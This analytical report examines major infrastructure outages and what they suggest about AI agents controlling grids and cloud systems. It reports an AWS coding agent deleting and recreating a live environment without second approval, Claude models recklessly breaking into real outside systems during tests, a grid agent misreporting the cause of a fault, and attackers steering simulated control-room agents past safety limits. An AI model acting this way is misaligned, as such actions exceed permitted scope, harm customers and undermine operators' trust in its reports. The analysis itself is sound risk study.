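On November 13, while Microsoft was still clearing its backlog, the network that connects US air traffic control centres became unstable. The trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and reached 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports, according to Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) information reported in Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). The government halted departures nationwide until 8:15 p.m., the longest such halt since the attacks of September 11, 2001. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled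 flights that day but said the halt had not caused all of them, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026).

On December 1, FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress that installing a new router on a flawed fibre-optic line had caused the nationwide ground stop, according to AP's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026). Technicians were working at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and Aero Crew News' *FAA Chief Details How Arkansas Router Installation Triggered Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) describes the work as a forced installation. Bedford said he was surprised that a device there could set off a flood of messages that overwhelmed the national network, according to Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026).

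The contractor for the work, L3Harris (2026), had given a different account the day before. It said two types of router had proved incompatible despite years of testing, and that a recent change from copper to fibre on one circuit had made the problem worse. It agreed that a "flooding" of messages had overwhelmed the network. It said it had taken immediate steps to prevent a repeat and had asked the router's manufacturer to change its software.

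Both accounts may be true, but they assign blame differently and call for different remedies. Better work on site could prevent a repeat if the installation was at fault, but if the routers were incompatible, even a careful technician could set off the same flood at another site until the software changes. Each side also has an interest in its own version. L3Harris would prefer a product flaw to a workmanship failure, and the FAA has to defend its supervision of the contractor, which anonymous sources questioned in CNN's *Sources dispute FAA’s account of oversight before nationwide ground stop* (Marsh, 2026).

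Neither side has published a full technical account of how the flood spread. Early official statements described a router sending out connection requests (Trapnell, *Who is L3Harris?*, 2026). Routers send such messages automatically and usually retry if they get no proper answer, so a bad connection can generate traffic without anyone issuing a command. L3Harris needed several hours to find the source (CBS News, *During nationwide ground stop, L3Harris struggled to find location of system outage*, 2026).

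Of the six outages, this one resulted the most from a human decision and the least from automated management. It also fits the view that old systems are the main danger, because the contractor was replacing ageing copper lines at the time. Air traffic controllers could stop new departures and keep aircraft safely on the ground, whereas a power grid cannot pause without cutting off its customers.

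### Faulty data sent everywhere at once

Three outages began with data that programs read, such as lists of threats or usage limits. Software companies usually release new code to a few machines first, but until recently many were less careful with this kind of data, because a new entry in a list seems harmless and is often urgent.

The security company CrowdStrike sends frequent updates that tell its software how to recognise new attacks. On July 19, 2024, one update made the software try to read a 21st input value when it had received only 20, which crashed Windows. An automatic check should have rejected the update, but a bug in the check let it through. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers crashed, including many at airlines and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many crashed computers could not stay on long enough to receive the correction,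 so technicians had to repair them one at a time.

At Google Cloud, a program called Service Control checks whether each request is authorised and within its customer's limits. In May 2025, Google added code to it that could not handle blank fields. It released the code region by region, but nothing used it yet, so the gradual release could not reveal the flaw. On June 12, someone added a policy with blank fields, and Google's database copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control then crashed repeatedly in every region. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty code within about 40. In the largest regions, the restarting programs queried the same database at once and overloaded it, which delayed full recovery there by about two hours.

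Cloudflare carries roughly a fifth of the world's web traffic. On November 18, 2025, its engineers changed the permissions on a database to make access more secure. An automated query that listed the features used to recognise bots then began returning duplicates, and the resulting file exceeded a limit of 200 entries. Cloudflare sends that file to its whole network every few minutes, and the traffic software crashed when it read the oversized version. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. This led engineers to suspect an attack. After about three hours they stopped producing new files and restored an old one.

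The CrowdStrike update crashed each computer directly, as in the earlier example of a bad instruction sent to 10,000 machines, so the failure did not spread from one computer to another. Google's faulty policy also did its initial damage directly, but the overloaded database then prolonged the outage.

### Why the damage outlasted the original fault

At CrowdStrike, Google Cloud and AWS, most of the disruption came after engineers had removed or disabled the original fault.

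| Outage | Time until engineers removed or disabled the fault | Time until service was largely back |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 minutes | About 10 days for 99 percent of computers |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | About 40 minutes | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes, longer for some products |
| AWS, October 2025 | 2 hours 37 minutes | 14 hours 32 minutes |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | About 3 hours | Mostly after 3 hours, fully after nearly 6 |
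| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Fix began after about 15 hours | 23 hours 50 minutes |
| US air traffic, November 2026 | No public figure | 4 hours 45 minutes |

More than four-fifths of the AWS outage came after engineers had restored the address record. Retry storms are a common cause of such delays. Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. A brief fault makes it slow, and every program that gets no answer tries three more times. The server now receives up to 3,200 requests a second, so it keeps failing after the fault has gone. Retries multiply when a request passes through several layers of software. If three layers each make up to four attempts, one click by a user can become 64 requests at the bottom.

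Retrying makes sense for an individual program, since most failures are brief and a second attempt usually works. To keep programs from all retrying at the same moment, engineers normally make them wait longer after each failure and add a random delay. Google's Service Control lacked this safeguard, and the company promised to add it.

Removing a machine that fails its health check is the right response if failures are rare and the check is accurate. But when AWS's checks failed on working machines, each removal left less capacity for the same traffic. At Microsoft, the failing servers were in fact unresponsive, but moving their traffic was still harmful because the servers that were still working had the same defect.

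An outage can also disable the tools engineers need to repair it. AWS had to restore some of its internal tools before the rest of the recovery could proceed. Its support centre had moved to another region as planned, but a faulty account check there prevented legitimate customers from opening support cases for almost three hours. Google could not post its first public notice for about an hour because its status page ran on the infrastructure that had failed.

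Such dependencies are hard to see beforehand. Customers around the world had trouble logging in to Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, that night because one feature relied on a service in northern Virginia. An engineer in another region could have checked every machine there without finding a problem.

### What fixed-rule automation can reveal about agents

An AI agent with permission to change configurations or take servers out of service would act through the same channels as this automation, so the outages are good evidence of how much damage one mistaken action could do. For example, an agent that deleted the DNS plan in use while cleaning up old ones would have left the same empty record.

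These outages are much weaker evidence of how often an AI agent would make such a mistake. The Enactors applied a rule about age and could not assess whether deleting a plan in use made sense. A capable agent might have noticed the problem. It might also have realised sooner than Microsoft's engineers that the load on the gateway came from missing servers. But an agent under orders to restore service quickly could equally have made things worse. AWS's engineers were cautious about restarting machines because they had no procedure for the situation. Such an agent might have restarted everything at once, or kept adding new machines while the network settings were already late.

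The six outages can't show whether automation makes networks less reliable overall, because published reports cover only the failures. Automated health checks and failovers also deal with broken machines every day without customers noticing, and AWS maintains hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB alone, far too many for people to update by hand.

The evidence counts against blaming most large failures on haste, since Microsoft's defective change was months old and AWS traced its failure to bad timing between routine updates. It also weakens the case that layers of protection would contain an AI agent's mistakes, at least in networks where the protection is itself software, because at both companies mechanisms meant to keep the service running made the outage larger. However, these networks recovered, in most cases within a day, and AWS machines that were already running stayed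 up throughout.

### Staged rollout

The most obvious way to limit the damage from a bad change is to release it gradually. An operator with 10,000 servers might send a new configuration to 100 of them, wait an hour, then send it to 1,000, and continue only if nothing goes wrong. If the change crashes every server that reads it, the operator loses 100 servers instead of 10,000. CrowdStrike introduced staged releases for its threat updates after the 2024 outage, and Google promised to release policy data gradually as well as code.

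A staged release catches a fault only if the fault appears during the early stages. Microsoft's defect passed through a release of several weeks because the conditions that triggered it had not yet occurred. Google's code passed because nobody was using it. The hypothetical cost-cutting grid agent would have passed a staged trial for a similar reason.

Testing a change on one component first limits the harm only if that component's connections also keep the damage from spreading. The router in El Dorado was a single device at a remote site, about as small a first stage as an operator could choose, but it still disrupted 17 control centres.

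Gradual release weakens security, because a threat update that takes two days to reach every computer leaves some unprotected during that time. Cloudflare ran into this problem on December 5, 2025, less than three weeks after its first outage. Hurrying to protect customers against a newly disclosed flaw in widely used web software, its engineers made one adjustment through a system that sent changes to the whole network at once. For about 25 minutes, the change caused errors for customers who accounted for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic. This outage is a much better documented example of a rushed security fix than the bank and NSA failures of November 2026.

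### Rollback

If a bad change gets through, engineers can go back to an earlier version. In October 2025, an accidental configuration change disrupted Azure Front Door, the service that directs internet traffic to Microsoft's cloud and to many customers' websites. A software defect had let the faulty configuration through. Microsoft blocked all further changes to stop the fault from spreading, then sent out its "last known good" configuration, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*. It also moved the portal customers use to manage their services off Front Door, because the portal depended on the system under repair.

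The outage still lasted about six and a half hours after Microsoft began restoring the old configuration. Part of the delay was deliberate. According to Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025), a notice to the university's users, the recovery was gradual so that returning traffic would not overload the system.

Rollback depends on a record of what changed, a working earlier version and machines that can still receive it. CrowdStrike had the correct file ready in little over an hour, but the crashed computers could not reliably download it. At AWS, the deletion left an inconsistent state that prevented the automation from applying any newer plan. Microsoft's gateway change had been in place so long that the quick tools for reversing recent changes did not cover it. An agent that makes hundreds of small changes a day would make rollback harder, because later changes might depend on earlier ones.

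### Limits on how fast automation may act

AWS said it would restrict one of its own safety mechanisms by adding a "velocity control", which limits how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. It also planned to slow incoming work based on the length of the queue, and to test how its server management software recovers at full scale. It kept the DNS Planner and Enactors switched off worldwide until it had fixed the race condition.

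Suppose a service has 100 servers and enough traffic to keep 60 fully busy. A fault in the health checks makes 50 working servers appear broken. If the software removes all 50, the other 50 have to do the work of 60, and they start to fail. If a limit stops the software after it has removed 20, the remaining 80 run at 75 percent of capacity and customers notice nothing.

If the health checks are right, the limit keeps some broken servers in use. With 50 servers broken and only 20 removed, 30 of the 80 still in use would be broken, and about 38 percent of requests would fail on the first attempt. That would be a bad outage, but the 50 working servers would be running at 75 percent of capacity. Removing every broken server would push them to 120 percent and might bring down the whole service. Such a limit therefore helps most when nobody knows whether the health checks are right.

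An operator could limit an AI agent in the same way, for instance by allowing it to take no more than 5 percent of servers out of service in an hour. But AWS's limit applies to each load balancer separately. If 200 load balancers received the same false signal, each could remove its full allowance of servers at once, and so could 200 agents with individual limits. To prevent that, the operator would also need a limit on the total, enforced by a system that does not rely on the same signal.

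## How much control AI agents hold and how they use it

In late 2026, AI systems control cooling equipment, warehouse robots and parts of some cloud services without a person approving each action. The grid operators that have publicly described their plans mostly use AI to make forecasts, check paperwork and advise staff. The agents with the most operational control therefore tend to work where a mistake is unlikely to black out a region, though a cloud failure can take down many other companies' services.

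Companies rarely publish which permissions their agents have. Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own announcements, some of which describe pilots or plans.

### Grid operators and air traffic control

PJM Interconnection coordinates the power grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, D.C. After an October meeting on AI, its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that PJM is "not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". He listed possible uses such as planning outages and assessing the health of transformers. The one tool he named as already deployed, HyperQ, reviews applications to connect new power plants, for example by checking whether the developer has proved control of the site. A mistake in that review could delay a power plant, but it would not disconnect a power line.

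Several other US projects involve the same kind of planning work. The utility Duke Energy uses AI to speed up parts of the grid connection process, according to Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster*. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, is working with MIT on machine learning for connection planning (Walton, 2026, *Machine Learning Curves*).

Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that utilities use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment needs maintenance first. Uneven results and a lack of audit trails are holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that an audit in New York nevertheless warned of a risk in utilities' "growing dependency" on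 AI.

An AI system that can't control any equipment can still do harm through its forecasts. If its forecast is 5 percent too low for an evening with 40,000 megawatts of demand, operators who trust it will start the evening 2,000 megawatts short and may have to use their reserves before any equipment fails.

The French grid operator RTE has organised competitions since 2019 in which AI agents run a simulated grid. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes agents closer to practical use. They run studies for transmission operators, for instance to test whether the grid could withstand a planned outage or to compare possible remedies. Someone in the control room would still have to act on the results.

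China has ambitious plans for AI in its energy industries, but it is hard to tell how much control they would give it. In December 2024 State Grid, the country's largest grid company, announced Guangming, a large AI model for the power industry. A government plan of September 2025 calls for at least five specialised models to be in use across the energy industries by 2027. Neither announcement shows that a language model can switch lines or change a plant's output on its own.

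Companies that trade power on the grid have handed more control to software than the companies that operate it. Tesla's Autobidder, for instance, automatically buys and sells power and directs large batteries, including one at Hornsdale in South Australia. It relies on forecasting and optimisation, and was in use years before language-model agents. This supports the argument that competition pushes traders towards automation sooner than it pushes grid operators.

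The US Federal Aviation Administration recently introduced SMART, an AI planning tool that gives recommendations to air traffic controllers. After the nationwide ground stop in November 2026, reporters asked whether SMART had contributed. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said it could not have, because it has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems controllers use to track aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). He said this on the evening of the outage, before investigators had found the cause, but later explanations also blamed network equipment.

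### Cooling, factories and warehouses

AI has directly controlled some industrial equipment for years. In 2018, Google announced that a system developed with its AI laboratory DeepMind was running the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors and predicts how different settings would affect energy use. It picks the settings that should use the least energy within safety limits. A local control system checks each instruction, and staff can take over at any time.

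In early 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI controller run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days as a pilot. The plant adopted the controller for regular use the following year. In 2025, Amazon announced that an AI model called DeepFleet was coordinating the movements of its warehouse robots, which numbered about a million at more than 300 sites.

These systems are AI agents too, but they can do far less than one built on a language model. The distillation controller adjusts valves on one column and cannot delete a database. Engineers can also list in advance everything such a controller can change, which is much harder to do for an agent that can write and run its own commands.

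Language-model agents have the most operational control in cloud computing, where engineers already make changes by typing commands. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, introduced in 2025, investigates failing services and can carry out repairs such as restarting them. Customers choose whether it needs approval first. Coding agents can also change live systems if an engineer gives them access.

### How a language-model grid agent works

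Language models are bad at calculating power flows. In the tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to calculate the flow on each line of a standard test grid with 118 buses, the points where lines, power plants and customers connect. Its answers were off by an average of 99 megawatts per line. When the model could hand the calculation to conventional software, the average error fell to 0.0025 megawatts.

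They found the same weakness in scheduling car chargers. Without other software, the older model GPT-4o drew up schedules that peaked at an average of 77 kilowatts at a site with a 50-kilowatt limit. It stayed within the limit when it used an optimisation program.

A grid agent therefore combines a language model with several other pieces of software:

1. The language model reads the request, decides what to try and writes instructions for the other tools.
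2. A solver calculates the voltages and power flows that would result.
3. A simulation holds a copy of the grid, so that the agent can try an action and see its effects.
4. Action tools change something, for example by opening a line, adjusting a power plant or cutting off some customers.

The agent repeats these steps until the solver finds no more problems or it runs out of attempts. In one example from the tutorial, an agent called GridDebugAgent saves a copy of a 14-bus grid, disconnects a line and runs the solver. Two buses are 7 and 9 percent above their normal voltage, which exceeds the 5 percent limit. The agent lowers the voltage settings of two generators, runs the solver again and finds both buses within the limit.

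The agent says in its final report that the line outage caused the high voltages. This is probably wrong, because in another example in the same tutorial, a different agent finds the same two voltages on the same test grid with every line in service. The repair worked, but an engineer who believed the report would probably have blamed the wrong equipment.

Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) built *GridMind*, a set of agents that mainly analyse a power grid. One agent finds the cheapest way to run the power plants, and another simulates the loss of each line in turn. Users can change the demand at a bus and ask what would happen, but the agents work only on test cases.

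Six language models used GridMind to name the five most critical lines on a 118-bus grid. Five models gave the same list and reported a worst overload of 137 percent. GPT-5 Mini's list differed by one line, and it reported a worst overload of 165 percent. Either the other five missed a worse outage or GPT-5 Mini reported an overload that would not occur. Jin and colleagues attributed the difference to the models but did not check the lists against a reference answer, although a computer can easily simulate each outage individually on a grid of this size.

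In *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025), a planning agent proposes a series of actions, such as opening switches, using batteries or cutting demand. A second agent carries them out on a copy of the grid, and a third checks the result and undoes the changes if they made matters worse. Four of the six language models tested fixed every scenario, while the two smallest fixed 63 and 44 percent.

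The largest grid in those tests had only 69 buses, and some of the solutions would be difficult to carry out in an emergency. For instance, the planner could place a new battery wherever it helped most, while a real operator has to use the batteries already in place. A scenario also counted as fixed even if the agent had cut some customers' power. Zhang, Saber and colleagues present the system as an exploration and say it isn't ready for real use.

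The action tools in all these experiments changed only a simulated grid. A grid operator could give such an agent control of a real grid by connecting the same tools to live equipment, without changing the language model. An outsider who read the agent's instructions might not be able to tell whether the grid was simulated or real.

### How well grid agents do in tests

Rojas and colleagues tested GridDebugAgent, which used GPT-4o, in July 2026 on 39 scenarios, 13 on each of three small grids. The scenarios included line outages, equipment failures and demand that the power plants could not meet. The agent succeeded only if the solver found no remaining violations, so claiming to have fixed the problem was not enough.

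| Test grid | Scenarios fully repaired | Violations before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 8 of 13 | 48 → 8 |
| 30 buses | 6 of 13 | 128 → 67 |
| 57 buses | 3 of 13 | 321 → 162 |

The agent repaired 17 of the 39 scenarios and cut violations from 497 to 237. The same model repaired only three when it had a single attempt and no access to the solver, so being able to test its ideas helped a great deal. But the agent needed about 13 tool calls per scenario on the smallest grid and over 42 on the largest, where it often ran out of attempts, and a regional grid has thousands of buses.

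GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better. *PowerAgentBench-SS*, by Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026), tested GPT-5.5 on double failures like the one behind the hypothetical regional blackout. The agent had to find the most dangerous pairs of outages on a grid with 39 buses and 46 lines and transformers. It could simulate 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs before naming the 20 it considered worst.

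GPT-5.5 found an average of 30 percent of the true worst 20 pairs of lines, though results varied widely between versions of the grid. Simulating 80 random pairs found 8 percent, and a simple rule that picked pairs of lines already carrying heavy loads found 52 percent. The agent could have matched this rule because its tools included a ranking by load, but it chose its simulations less well.

None of the four language models tried to reduce the overloads they found, although they also had a tool for that. The task made this step optional, so their inaction is weak evidence of what they would do if ordered to protect the grid. Mylonas and colleagues also used a simplified model of the grid that leaves out voltage.

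On a real grid, an agent could check a much smaller share of the possibilities. Texas has more than 7,600 lines, which form about 29 million pairs. An agent that adjusts power flows to save money would need to judge well which pairs to simulate, or use software that chooses them.

Agents do much better on narrower tasks. In *PowerAgentBench-Dyn*, Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues (2026) gave three Anthropic agents a computer model of a solar plant that had badly chosen controller settings and failed all eight quality tests. The agents could change four settings and had five attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 repaired the plant model in all ten of their runs, usually on the first attempt, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so in nine.

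In a second task, agents had to estimate how dangerous ten short circuits would be, simulate the worst three and test remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every run, the Anthropic models completed 70 to 90 percent, and a small open model completed none. A run counted as complete if the agent finished each stage within the rules, whether or not it ranked the short circuits correctly.

*PowerBench* (2026) found that several leading models analysed single devices reasonably well but struggled when a question involved multiple devices. Many of the failures came after the agent had retrieved the information it needed. This is worrying for cascades because an agent could pass a test on each device and still misunderstand how the devices affect one another.

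These results can't be used to estimate accident rates, because the tests used small grids and models that are no longer the strongest, and a failed repair in a simulation does no damage. The tests also don't measure how careful an agent would be with live equipment.

### The AWS outage of December 2025

The best-known infrastructure incident attributed to a language-model agent took place at AWS. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, make changes to a system customers use. According to The Decoder, the newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter and said that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption in mid-December.

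AWS employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools that person's permissions. The engineers had also made the changes without a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require, according to the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Employees described a second incident involving another agent, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon said the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service.

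Amazon responded publicly around February 20. It blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, in one of the company's 39 regions. Amazon said nobody had contacted it about the interruption. It also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

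The two accounts could both be correct, because Amazon explained why Kiro was able to make the change, while the newspaper's sources described what Kiro did with that ability. Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion whatever tool the engineer used. But permissions don't determine which allowed action a user takes, and an experienced engineer with the same access might have looked for a less drastic repair. Without the full internal review, outsiders can't tell how reasonable the deletion looked at the time.

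In March, a similar dispute followed outages on Amazon's shopping site. The Financial Times had linked several of them to AI-written code and later corrected part of its report. Amazon said that only one of the outages had involved AI tools, and that the cause of that outage was unrelated to AI. It said an engineering team had made a mistake, and Amazon's systems had let the mistake affect more than it should have. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, thought the company had begun to sound defensive.

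The December incident is evidence that a company had given a language-model agent operational control of a live system, apparently with nobody else checking the change. The damage stayed within one service in one region, so it was not a cascade. By contrast, the fixed-rule automation behind the October 2025 outage disrupted many services for a similar length of time.

### How agents behave with real access

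Agents can also make a small failure worse by continuing to work on it. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) quotes the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, who warns that an agent may make one wrong decision and then take further actions based on it. Suppose an agent detects that an overloaded database is slow and restarts it. Every program that uses the database then reconnects at once, which increases the load. The agent finds the database even slower and restarts it again. The repeated restarts keep the database offline, even though each one follows a standard repair procedure.

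In cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real outside systems because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

A grid agent could mistake a live control system for a simulation, since developers train and test such agents almost entirely on simulated grids. It might then try an action just to see what happened.

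Agents may also act unsafely because someone misleads them. In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that a persistent attacker could sometimes cause teams of AI operators in a simulated nuclear control room to cross a safety limit.

### The access a cascade would need

An agent's own actions could bring down a large system quickly only if four conditions were met. The agent must have write permission, meaning it can change the system as well as read data from it. Its changes must reach many sites or machines, and it must act faster than people can respond. There must also be no independent check that would stop a harmful change.

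These conditions multiply one another's effects. If an agent makes ten harmful changes a minute and staff need 30 minutes to notice and stop it, it will make 300 changes. The company loses 300 machines if each change affects one machine, but if each affects every machine in a region, the first change alone may take down the region. An independent check that blocked nine out of ten harmful changes would cut the total to 30, which helps much more when each change affects one machine than when each affects a whole region.

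| Current use | Write permission | Reach | Speed | Check outside the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice to grid operators and air traffic controllers | No | Depends on what staff do with it | As fast as staff act | Staff decide |
| Data-centre cooling | Yes | One data centre at a time, though several use similar software | Minutes | Local control system and staff |
| AI-controlled distillation column | Yes | One column | Seconds to minutes | The plant's own safety systems |
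| Warehouse robots | Yes | Hundreds of sites use the same model | Seconds | Sensors and emergency stops |
| Automated battery trading | Yes | One or more large batteries | Seconds | Battery protection and grid controls |
| Cloud agent with an engineer's permissions | Yes | Everything the engineer can change | Seconds | Sometimes none |

Cloud agents come closest to combining write permission, freedom from approval, speed and wide reach. In the AWS incident, Kiro reportedly had write permission, worked without a second approval and could act faster than a person could review each step. The damage seems to have stayed small because Kiro's reach was limited. An agent with the same freedom and access to a worldwide configuration system could cause a failure like those at Google and Cloudflare in 2025. No public report shows that a company has given an agent this combination of access, but it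 is hard to rule out because companies are secretive about permissions.

No publicly known AI deployment at a grid operator has all four. The documented uses at PJM and other US operators lack even the first, which is good evidence that language-model agents could not bring down those grids directly in 2026. It is weaker evidence about the next few years, because the experimental agents already have tools for switching lines and changing generation.

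Two of the conditions, speed and reach, can also come from outside the individual agent. The hypothetical cost-cutting agent didn't have to act fast, because the grid did. Reach can come from many agents acting at once, as when a million household agents switch on car chargers together. A company that reviewed only each agent's permissions would approve all of these household agents.

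## Whether human operators could intervene in time

To stop a cascade, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, find the cause, choose a remedy and carry it out before the system passes the point where no remedy would work. People can therefore intervene in time only if

time to detect + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act < time to collapse

Suppose the operators of a grid need 2 minutes to notice an overloaded line, 5 to find the cause, 3 to agree on a remedy and 10 to carry it out. Their response takes 20 minutes, which is too long if the failure can no longer be stopped after 15. Skipping the discussion would still leave them 2 minutes late, but a remedy that took 4 minutes instead of 10 would let them finish with a minute to spare.

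An operator can switch a power line in a minute or so, but starting a power plant may take an hour or more. As a problem develops, the slower remedies stop being useful first, often before anyone is sure there is a problem.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), ENTSO-E's presentation of the findings, attributes the blackout to a combination of weaknesses in how Spain controlled voltage, none of which involved an AI agent.

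Unlike earlier European blackouts, the 2025 Iberian blackout started with voltage that rose too high. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains that voltage depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and producing it raises the voltage. Power lines absorb it when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded, so voltage tends to rise when lines carry less power. Operators can lower the voltage with shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, or with conventional power plants that adjust continuously. This equipment has to be close to the problem because reactive power doesn't travel well over long distances.

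That morning, wind and solar plants supplied about 70 percent of Spain's generation, much of it in the south-west, where few conventional plants were running. A conventional plant that should have helped control the voltage there had broken down the evening before. According to Digital Substation, the grid still met the N-1 rule in all the operators' calculations that morning. Modern Power Systems reports that the voltage began to vary more than usual from about 9:00, and shortly after 10:30 it briefly came close to Spain's upper limit of 435 kilovolts in part of the main network.

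Power, voltage and frequency on the Spanish grid swung back and forth for almost five minutes from 12:03, and again for more than three minutes from 12:19. Operators at Red Eléctrica, which runs the grid, responded within a minute or two. They reduced exports to France under a protocol agreed with the French operator and reconnected power lines to strengthen the network. The voltage had dipped during the swings, so they also switched off eight reactors between 12:04 and 12:24, according to the log in the Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025).

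The swings died away, but the voltage rose because lower exports and extra lines left each line carrying less power. Switching off the reactors raised it further. The operators had intervened in time to deal with the problem they could see, but had brought the grid closer to a different one. They were trained and followed an agreed procedure, and each step made sense on its own.

The operators also noticed the rising voltage, and switched on five reactors between 12:26 and 12:28. By 12:30 the voltage was between 410 and 420 kilovolts and falling. Anyone watching the readings could reasonably have thought the worst was over.

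| Time | Events | What operators could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 to 12:03 | Voltage varies more, with larger changes after 10:30 | Start another power plant, in about 90 minutes |
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Two periods of swings | Change exports, switch lines and reactors |
| 12:22 to 12:32 | Voltage rises, then eases | Switch on more reactors by hand |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants cut output by about 500 MW, and voltage climbs | Switch on one or two reactors at most |
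| 12:32:57 to 12:33:18 | Just over 2,000 MW of wind and solar power disconnects | Nothing by hand |
| 12:33:18 to 12:33:24 | Spain and Portugal separate from France and collapse | Nothing by hand |

The final voltage rise began at 12:32. Spanish rules required most wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When large plants cut their output, they absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage at one substation climbed from 413 to 428 kilovolts in 57 seconds.

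At 12:32:57 a protection relay disconnected a transformer near Granada, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Plants near Badajoz disconnected 19 seconds later, and then plants in five provinces within about a second. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power and left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose further and more relays tripped. The power lines to France disconnected 24 seconds after the transformer, at 12:33:21.

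Some of the relays tripped at voltages that the rules required their plants to withstand. Several conventional plants also absorbed less reactive power than they should have, and operators had no live display of the shortfall, according to pv magazine. As the frequency fell, the automatic system that had saved western Europe's grid in 2006 disconnected customers as designed. This time, the disconnections made the voltage problem worse because those customers had been absorbing reactive power. According to Bialek, the investigators found that blocking the disconnections would not have prevented the collapse.

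About 42 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was still disconnected at 12:32, and operators had to connect it manually. Earlier they had taken around two minutes to connect five reactors. At that pace, they could have connected perhaps three in the 78 seconds before the voltage rose uncontrollably, and only if they had recognised the danger at once. In France, about half the reactors can connect automatically when voltage rises quickly. The panel recommended automatic control of reactors, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

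Red Eléctrica (2025) had argued that reactors are the wrong tool to make up for power plants that fail to control voltage as the rules require. This is technically fair, since a reactor is either on or off while a plant can adjust continuously. But the company had an interest in shifting attention to the plants' owners, and in April 2026 Spain's competition regulator opened investigations into both the company and the owners. The panel's simulations suggest that a larger reserve of any kind of equipment able to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

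The operators tried to add the power plant in the south that could start fastest. It had shut down at 9:00 and was still hot, but it needed an hour and a half to start. At 12:26 they confirmed that it would run from 14:00, but by then Spain had been without power for almost an hour and a half. If they had ordered it soon after the larger voltage changes at 10:30, it could have been running by about noon. It is uncertain whether one more plant would have been enough, and the voltage was still within its limits at 10:30. Companies later told the government's committee that voltage had also been unstable on January 31, March 19, and April 22 and 24, so people had weeks to prepare for a failure of this kind, even though they had almost no time to react to it.

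### The hour lost in 2003

In the North American blackout of August 14, 2003, people had much longer to act. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working at about 14:14. The grid was still within its limits shortly before 15:05, when the company lost the first of several major lines to contact with trees, according to BTW Media, drawing on the official investigation. Lines kept failing and voltage kept falling for about another hour before the cascade became uncontrollable. By 16:11, Ontario and much of the northeastern United States had lost power, according to CBC News' *Indepth* (2003).

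FirstEnergy's operators were unaware of the danger for most of that hour because their screens showed no new alarms and conditions appeared normal. More than 90 minutes passed before they began to suspect a fault in the alarm software, according to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). That left them at most about 20 minutes to identify the lines they had lost, decide what to do and act.

The joint US-Canadian task force concluded that cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line tripped could have prevented the wider blackout. Operators can order that in minutes, but nobody cuts off hundreds of thousands of customers without strong evidence that it is necessary, and the operators didn't have that evidence.

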